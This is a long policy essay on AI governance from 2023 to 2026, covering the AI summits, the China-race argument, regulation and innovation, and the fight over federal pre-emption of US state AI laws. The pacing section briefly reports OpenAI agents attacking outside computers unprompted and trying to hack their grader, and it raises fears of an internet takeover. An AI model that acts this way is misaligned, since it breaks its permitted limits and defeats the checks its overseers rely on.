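| Summit | Official name | Stated agenda | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most capable general models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China, signed a declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
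| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries signed a statement; the US and the UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, planet and progress", with seven working groups, one of them on safe and trusted AI | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration, including the US and China |

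Each summit's agenda was broader than the last. The Paris organisers made work a separate theme, and the summit's statement covered AI's use of energy. The Indian organisers wanted poorer countries to share in computing power and data. The British white paper had excluded several of these subjects, and the summits that took them up could not make binding rules about them.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley declaration was to meet again. Abiri blames rivalry between the great powers, which makes each wary of limits that might bind it more than its competitor. Rivalry is probably part of the reason, but a two-day meeting of 28 governments rarely produces a treaty on any subject. The hosts' interests also explain some of the change in agenda. France had an AI company, Mistral, to promote,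 and India wanted to speak for countries that build few large models.

In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The British government gave different reasons for refusing to sign the statement, saying it was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

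### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A year earlier, in its response to the white-paper consultation, the government had praised the institute as the first government-backed body of its kind. Ministers now said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

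In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said regulation and censorship had been holding innovators back. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which favours light rules, welcomed the centre's new focus on "promoting rather than restricting AI". But the old institute never had the power to restrict AI. It wrote guidance and tested models that companies volunteered, and R Street itself notes that Congress had given the institute's parent agency few regulatory powers.

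The institutes' work changed less than their names. Both kept testing models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The larger loss was the work on bias, which had counted as "safety", broadly defined, but did not fit under "security". Fairness had been one of the five principles in the 2023 white paper.

### Losing to China

American politicians added China to the comparison, arguing that a rule which slowed American companies would hand China the lead. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026 by the news site Transformer, traces the idea to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that limits on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and by the end of 2019 competition was a common theme in Congress's posts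 on AI. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI".

By 2025 the idea of a race had reached the title of a Senate hearing. On 8 May the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, held "Winning the AI Race", the hearing at which Altman called prior approval disastrous. Announcing the hearing, Cruz said that America would beat China by out-innovating it and not by imposing "European-style regulations". The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also said that she wanted to beat China. All four witnesses were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and their companies stood to profit from an American win.

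That spring, the White House had asked the public for ideas for an AI plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google and Anthropic made similar appeals, as Abiri shows, although Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models for security risks.

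President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster and discouraging state AI laws. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, objects that the government was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

The plan included safety measures. It supported research into the inner workings of AI models and how to control them, and it called for checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. It addressed dangers that an enemy could exploit, but it also told officials to remove references to several domestic concerns (misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion) from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

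### Is China racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about talk of a race before most politicians had taken it up, and looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has since written that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to human-level AI is between American companies. He adds that many people who promote the story profit from it through investments or looser rules.

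Transformer's article, which draws on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the main evidence. China's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Chinese government has not centralized the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation that has supported work on catastrophic risk, is involved in the events the article describes.

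This evidence counts against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, but less strongly against a serious contest. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build artificial general intelligence. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri, who criticizes the race argument, finds similar reasoning in Beijing and notes that the Chinese government's private discussions are hard to study. Published strategies may not reveal what its leaders intend.

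The best defence of the race argument holds even if China is not building AI as fast as it can. If advanced AI gives a country great military and economic power, and China is close enough to catch up, then limits that bind only American companies shift some of that power to a government that does not share democratic values. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would have this effect. In a 2024 essay he proposed that democracies build AI quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican whose committee handles AI bills in the House, has called it "extremely naive" to limit America and expect China to follow.

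The risk of losing the AI race to China is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against smaller measures. METR estimated for California's legislators that safety testing costs at most a few per cent of the price of a large training run. China also has its own rules. Before its 2023 regulation on generative AI took effect, officials dropped a plan to license every service in advance, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. For the argument to hold against smaller measures, American companies would have to lose the race because of rules lighter than some that their Chinese rivals already follow.

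Abiri breaks the argument for deregulation into three assumptions, all of which have to be true:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules cost enough speed to matter.
3. Being first makes a country safer than careful deployment would.

Abiri cites Stanford University figures showing that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent on a popular public ranking in January 2024. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 per cent, although American companies had received about twelve times as much private investment as Chinese companies in 2024. He concludes that countries are accepting lasting risks for an advantage of a few months.

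The same figures can support the other side, because a shorter delay is enough to lose a smaller lead. The value of a few months also depends on what a country can do with them. Abiri grants that the bargain might be rational if a year's advantage were decisive. This possibility looks more serious now that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, since a small lead could grow instead of fading. But mistakes would also be hardest to correct under those conditions, which strengthens the case for both speed and caution.

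Another weakness of the race argument is that it can support opposite policies. Amodei used it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue for selling them there so that China would depend on American technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, talk of a race could push it into one.

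### Do rules reduce innovation?

The standard evidence that safety rules hold back innovation is a comparison with Europe. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) reports that in 2023 AI companies attracted about $8 billion in venture capital in the EU, $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. In a 2024 report, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed restrictive and inconsistent rules for part of Europe's weak competitiveness, an argument later used to support the EU's simplification law.

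The AI Act cannot explain much of that gap, since it only entered into force in August 2024. Csernatoni, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives more weight to a shortage of investors willing to take risks, divided national markets and dependence on foreign cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds about 2 per cent. But she concedes that a reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors before they start.

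Better evidence for a trade-off comes from the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps presumably depended on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop, so we can't judge from the counts alone how much of the loss was bad for users.

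Fox (2026) reports in *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* that California companies received 60 per cent of all American venture capital in 2025 and 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, just after SB 53 took effect. The law clearly did not scare investors away. But it is a mild law, and a few very large deals can dominate such figures, so they are weak evidence of how investors would react to a strict one. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have not taken effect, so researchers have few AI laws whose effects they can measure.

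Rules can also attract investment. Abiri cites a study of Britain's financial "sandbox", which lets new companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The study found that admitted companies raised about 15 per cent more capital. Regulators chose who got in, though, and their approval may have reassured investors more than any rule did. Abiri also cites research on environmental law, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness and some increase in inventions for cleaner technology.

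Regulation can help people who work on safety inside AI companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, finds that staff often cite existing or expected laws to persuade managers to fund such work. They can present it as a condition of doing business in a regulated market instead of an optional ethical exercise. The finding rests largely on practitioners' own accounts, but it suggests that a law can have useful effects before it applies, and that postponing one may weaken the staff's case.

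A rule can also change who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells an AI model and firms that build products on it. The provider invests an amount n in safety, and each firm then adds

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k_m is the level of safety that competition would lead the firms to offer anyway, and ρ determines how much of the provider's effort carries over to their products. Suppose k_m is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider invests 16, it contributes √16 = 4 and each firm adds 6. If a law makes the provider invest 49, it contributes 7 and each firm adds 3. The products are as safe as before, because the firms have cut back. They become safer only when the provider's contribution exceeds 10, which requires it to invest more than 100.

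In the model, a rule for providers does not reduce total investment in safety, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. A rule for finished products that demands no more than k_m has no effect. The model describes an imagined market with perfect enforcement, so its results show what could happen but not how often it does. They suggest that how strict a rule is and whom it binds matter more than whether there is a rule at all.

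### Innovation for whom?

Even the right choice between innovation and safety would leave open who gains from innovation. While California was taking in record investment, its technology industries had 107,900 fewer jobs than in August 2022, a fall of 11 per cent, according to Fox. AI may not be the main cause, because companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had since risen. But if innovation is measured only by investment, those years count as a success.

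Donelan's foreword mentioned the fear of losing jobs and expressed hope that AI would take over monotonous tasks, but it proposed no measure in case that hope was wrong. Energy entered the American debate mainly as a shortage. Anthropic warned the White House in 2025 that developers might move abroad if they could not get enough power, and the Action Plan promised faster construction. Residents had a different concern about the same demand for power, which was that a data centre would increase their electricity bills.

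Market power is easy to overlook in debates about innovation because industry witnesses often speak on behalf of small companies, as Leach found in Altman's Senate testimony. Small firms do bear heavier paperwork costs, but they may also suffer when a few large companies control the chips and cloud services they need. The largest sums in politics do not come from small firms. A campaign fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry.

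Governments regularly choose which innovation to support. The British white paper announced £900 million for a research computing programme that would include a machine able to run large AI models. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. The same money could have gone to tools for nurses, or to cheaper ways of testing models. Asking whether a policy is "pro-innovation" does not help governments choose among these options, because all of them are innovation.

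### The argument over pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. They wrote that their companies might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as AI systems helped to build the next generation. And a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face and others without being asked, and had tried to hack the system grading their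 work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.
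3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be much harder to agree on.

For years, companies told governments that America would lose its lead if it was cautious. Then the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei still worried about China, but argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War limits on missiles left each side able to deter the other.

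Trump was unmoved, saying on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to slow themselves down if they were so worried, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed. A few days later, Sacks called the idea that AI would wipe out humanity a "hoax" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

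Sacks had a point, since nothing stopped a company from slowing down. But a company that slows alone may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival, as the employees had described. The suspicion among Sacks's allies that the largest firms wanted rules to protect their position also deserves an answer. Amodei's second step would have competing companies agree to limit what they develop. Competition law normally discourages such agreements because they can harm customers, a difficulty he acknowledged. A government could reduce the danger by setting the limits itself and letting smaller companies and the public take part, but his outline left that design for later.

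Some politicians rejected the terms of the argument. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to pause the most advanced AI development and create a federal agency, and described AI as an arms race to end rather than win. He and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cruz had held a 2025 hearing that portrayed prior approval as helping China, but he was now negotiating a bill with Klobuchar that could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models.

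In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI between the United States and China. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included this in its written statements after the talks.

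## What was set aside when the question became who should regulate?

In May 2025, two weeks after Ted Cruz held a Senate hearing on winning the AI race, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Americans had mostly argued about what AI rules should require, but now they argued as much about which government could write them.

The legal tool is pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress has often used it. Since 1966 federal law has set safety standards for cars and stopped states from imposing different ones. In 1978 Congress began to abolish federal control of airline fares and barred states from regulating them, on the theory that competition would control fares instead. The House's AI clause resembled the airline law, except that Congress had never regulated AI.

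Baumgartner and Jones would call the dispute over who should regulate AI a fight over venue. Members of Congress could take a side in it without giving any opinion on hiring software, deepfakes or chatbots for children. People who cared about those subjects had to push to get them back into the debate.

### What the House passed

The clause was section 43201 of the tax and spending bill that President Trump called "big, beautiful". The Congressional Record of 21 May 2025, available on GovInfo, prints it in full. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any score or recommendation that came from statistics or data analysis and materially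 influenced a human decision, so the ban covered laws on simple formulas for ranking tenants as well as laws on chatbots.

States could still enforce laws meant to make AI easier to adopt. Shortly before the vote, the House also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under that exemption, a state could have jailed someone for making a sexual deepfake, but it could not have enforced a special law letting the victim sue.

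Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), by an advocacy group that opposed the clause, also lists generally applicable laws among the exceptions. These are laws, such as those against fraud, that treat AI like any other tool. But the drafting made that exception uncertain. A law had to meet three conditions joined by the word "and", and one was that its main purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI or to reduce bureaucratic obstacles to doing so, which is not the purpose of any fraud law. A court might have kept such laws in force by deciding that they do not regulate AI at all, but companies could have litigated the question.

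The clause set no federal standard. It did not require companies to test models, warn customers or explain decisions. It could arguably even have suspended San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city departments, since that ordinance restricts the use of an AI system.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024, and about a year later the idea was included in a tax bill that Republicans were determined to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, with support from the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, that it surprised people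 who followed the industry. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May without a separate floor vote on the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no.

### What "patchwork" means

Supporters of the ban argued that there would be too many AI rules and rarely defended having none. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, in *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Value the Markets. At Cruz's hearing, Altman had said he could not see how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules.

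Working backwards from the remedy, as Bacchi does, shows that the word "patchwork" makes variety the problem. One strict national law would solve it, but so would one lax law, or a ban on state laws with nothing in their place. People who wanted very different things could therefore make the same complaint, and agreeing with it did not commit anyone to a view on how companies should behave.

Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, published in a libertarian magazine sympathetic to the moratorium, counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 bills pending. But only about one in eight of the AI bills that MultiState listed for 2024 became law, and many AI laws bind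 only state agencies or people who make deepfakes, so a small software company faces far fewer than 1,000 sets of duties.

The case for a national rule is still serious, particularly for the most capable models. A developer trains such a model once, releases it everywhere, and cannot sensibly make one version for California and another for Texas. If California sets conditions on training, people in Ohio live with the results but have no vote in Sacramento. This democratic objection would hold even if compliance were free. Compliance does cost money, and lawyers' fees weigh more on a ten-person firm than on Google. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and only it can make agreements with other countries. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, added in Bloomberg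 Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a law written by both parties would survive changes in Congress and the White House.

The case for state regulation starts with how little Congress had done. "Congress is incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public," Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, wrote in a passage quoted by UNB. Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, made the same complaint, and dozens of his colleagues from both parties signed a letter against the clause. Many harms from AI also happen in a particular place. A landlord in Denver who rejects a tenant on a program's advice is subject to Colorado's housing law, and states have long supervised landlords, insurers and schools.

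States can also find out which rules work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills failed to pass and that those which became law mostly matched what companies already did. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act ended up nearly alike without Congress acting. For frontier models, then, the patchwork of conflicting state laws was largely a prediction. States did write quite different laws on hiring tools, chatbots and deepfakes, but those are also the subjects where local control makes the most sense.

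The arguments for national regulation are all reasons to pass a federal law, but none of them justifies suspending state laws before one exists. The airline precedent adds little support for doing so, because competition can lower fares but does little for a tenant rejected by a landlord's software.

### Kids, creators and conservatives

Senate Republicans were passing the tax bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget, and a flat ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. Cruz's version therefore required states to accept a "temporary pause" on AI laws to be eligible for additional broadband funding, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. The new fund held $500 million, but opponents argued that the wording endangered the whole $42 billion broadband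 programme. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the provision. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had questioned Altman about songwriters in 2023, asked whom the pause would leave unprotected. Her state had a stake in the answer because its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Nashville's music industry had campaigned for the law. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes her on years of work with state legislators and parents.

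Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz reached a deal that cut the pause to five years and, according to Particle News' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*, exempted state laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. But a state law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could still have gone to court over the laws the deal was supposed to protect.

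Blackburn withdrew from the compromise on the night of Monday, 30 June 2025. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and for online privacy. No version of the provision had included such a federal standard. Early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, treated her amendment as the sign that the compromise had collapsed.

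The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Opponents also had reasons besides protecting children and musicians. Some Republicans objected because their states already had AI laws they valued, and because the pause put popular internet grants at risk, as Axios (2025) reported. A senator from a rural state could have voted to remove the provision to protect those grants, without any view on AI.

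Still, the winning side had changed what the vote was about, from who should regulate AI to who would lose out if states could not. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) quotes Maria Cantwell of Washington on "good state consumer protection laws". Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* quotes a statement by Ed Markey of Massachusetts that Congress would not sell out "our kids and local communities".

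The moratorium's opponents did not all have the same influence. In its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America complained that the ban would have disarmed those protecting consumers and workers. But the deal that nearly passed had no exemption for workers or for people whom software turns down for a job or a flat. Cruz needed the vote of Blackburn, a fellow Republican, which gave her causes leverage. Civil rights groups and unions were arguing mainly to Democrats, who were going to vote no anyway.

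### An order in place of a law

The proposal to pre-empt state AI laws returned within five months. In late 2025 Trump pressed Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders gave up on doing so in early December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

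In the order Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". His main instructions were these:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace state ones.
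- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state rules.

State child safety measures were also exempt here, but only in part. The draft law was to leave them alone, along with state measures on data centres and the states' own use of AI, but the task force could still sue over any of these. The order set no federal standard and only directed others to consider one.

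An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can make such law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has used this argument to contest every pre-emption move since the order. The task force could argue that a state law unfairly burdens trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pig farming although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The task force may have a better chance arguing that a disclosure rule compels companies to speak. A lawsuit can also change a state's behaviour before any court rules on it.

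### Colorado

Trump's order singled out one state law by name, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. It covered education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential public services. Developers and users of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. An employer who used such a system had to assess its effects every year, tell applicants about it, explain any rejection, and let rejected applicants correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. Its requirements were close to what California's AB 2930 had tried to do and to the EU's rules on high-risk uses.

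In the order, Trump claimed that the Colorado law might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The concern has a real basis, because equalizing approval rates would make a lender's decisions somewhat less accurate if its program predicts defaults accurately and one group defaults more often. But the law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal rates, and a company could show that care largely through its paperwork.

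Colorado's AI law was in trouble long before it drew Trump's attention. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed it with a letter warning that a state-by-state patchwork could hold back innovation, and asked the legislature to revise it. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. That August, Polis called a special session, mainly because the federal tax bill, which had passed in July without the AI moratorium, had left a hole in the state's budget. Legislators tried again to amend the AI law, but talks broke down over how to divide responsibility between the companies that develop AI systems and the businesses that use them. The legislature instead postponed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

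In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will still have to tell people when automated tools help make important decisions and give reasons for unfavourable ones. The new law drops the duty of care against discrimination and the annual assessments.

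Federal pressure probably wasn't the main cause of Colorado's retreat from its AI law. The state's businesses, hospitals and schools had lobbied against the law from the beginning, the governor disliked it, and the first postponement came eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The lawsuit added a deadline and a cost to a fight that the law's supporters were already losing. But the federal argument gave legislators a respectable reason for delay. They could put off protecting job applicants by saying that Congress should do it, without ever saying that applicants didn't need protection.

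### The White House names its price

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. According to Biometric Update, states would keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, as well as their zoning powers over data centres. They would also decide how their own police and schools use AI. A city could therefore keep banning its police from using facial recognition, which the 2025 House clause had put in doubt.

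The White House says states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

The opponents of 2025 had moved the White House far enough that its list of exemptions gave something to nearly every group that had caused trouble in the Senate. But keeping "general" laws gives less than it seems to. A state's law against job discrimination would still apply to an employer who uses an AI program, but few applicants would know to rely on it unless the employer had to tell them about the program. That disclosure requirement is the kind of AI-specific rule that the White House might call an undue burden.

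### Trading state laws for federal ones

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan made the first proposal to offer a detailed federal standard in return for pre-emption. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would for three years pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that states could still regulate how people use AI. The draft thus assigns model-level regulation to Washington and use-level regulation to the states.

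In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework. It would cover the risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophe match those in California's SB 53, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

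OpenAI had published a similar idea two days earlier. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Copying the states' laws fits poorly with the complaint that states were making a mess, and it gives some support to the people who had called the states laboratories for policy.

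| Proposal | What would happen to state AI laws | Federal standard in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House clause, May 2025 | States could not enforce most of them for ten years | None |
| Cruz's Senate version, June 2025 | States would pause them to qualify for new broadband money | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | A five-year pause, with exemptions for children's safety and artists' likenesses | None |
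| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money | None; agencies and advisers were to propose one |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would override "undue burdens" and any rules on development | A light one, for Congress to write |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Congress would override laws on developing models for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection for frontier developers |

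The draft would not replace every state law it pre-empted. Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal versions would replace them, but listed California's AB 2013 as simply pre-empted. That law makes developers publish a summary of their training data, one of the few ways an author or musician can find out whether a company has used her work. Blackburn had won protection for performers' voices and faces, but the question of what companies take for training was set aside again.

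The draft deliberately left out children's safety because, as IAPP noted, a separate package of bills in the House Energy and Commerce Committee already covered it. Dividing legislation this way is reasonable, but the separate bills could fail even if the main one passes, as happened in Europe, where the main law passed and the separate liability law did not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that states had already done far more for children and consumers than the draft would.

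The line between development and use is also hard to draw. Colorado's 2024 law had required the developer of a hiring program to document its known risks of discrimination and pass that information to employers. A court could treat that requirement as a rule about development, which the draft would displace, or as a rule about use, which it would leave in place. The employer's own duties would survive either way, but if the developer's duty were displaced, the employer might lack the information needed to carry them out.

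LawAI, a legal research institute, judged the draft the best federal attempt so far at governing frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The union federation AFL-CIO and the ACLU opposed the pre-emption, and a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted to override "bad local policies" but preferred to wait for a bill from the Energy and Commerce Committee. Three years of pre-emption was a great improvement on ten, but it was still a long time in AI. Three years before the draft appeared, Altman had only just explained ChatGPT to the Senate.

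In the same weeks, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked who should own AI, a question neither side of the pre-emption dispute had taken up. He proposed a public fund that would hold a half stake in the major AI companies, arguing that they had built their products from everyone's writing and art. Trump said he would talk to companies about giving the public a share. Such a fund would be federal, so the argument against a patchwork of state laws did not apply to it.

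### Floor or ceiling?

In July a bipartisan group introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) lists audits and transparency reports among the bill's requirements. The separation made it possible to discuss what developers should do without settling every dispute about the states.

A national rule could also have left room for state laws. A federal law can set a ceiling, so that no state may be stricter, or a floor, so that states may add to it. Congress has done both. Federal medical-privacy rules are a floor, so states can protect patients' records more strictly. The 2003 law on junk email was a ceiling, and displaced a tougher California law two weeks before that law was due to take effect. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the Obernolte–Trahan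 draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling". Hung (2026) had seen a worse problem in the 2025 moratorium, which threatened to leave no room for any local voice.

In November 2026, House plans shifted to a federal floor, meaning minimum rules that would leave stronger state laws in place. Companies would get only part of what they wanted, since a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law. A floor would address the more defensible half of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because people in states with no AI law would get some protection. It would also remove companies' main incentive to accept a weak federal law, which was that it would free them from strong state ones. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected that the Democrats' midterm gains would not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard.

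## Does the wording of a question change what the public seems to want?

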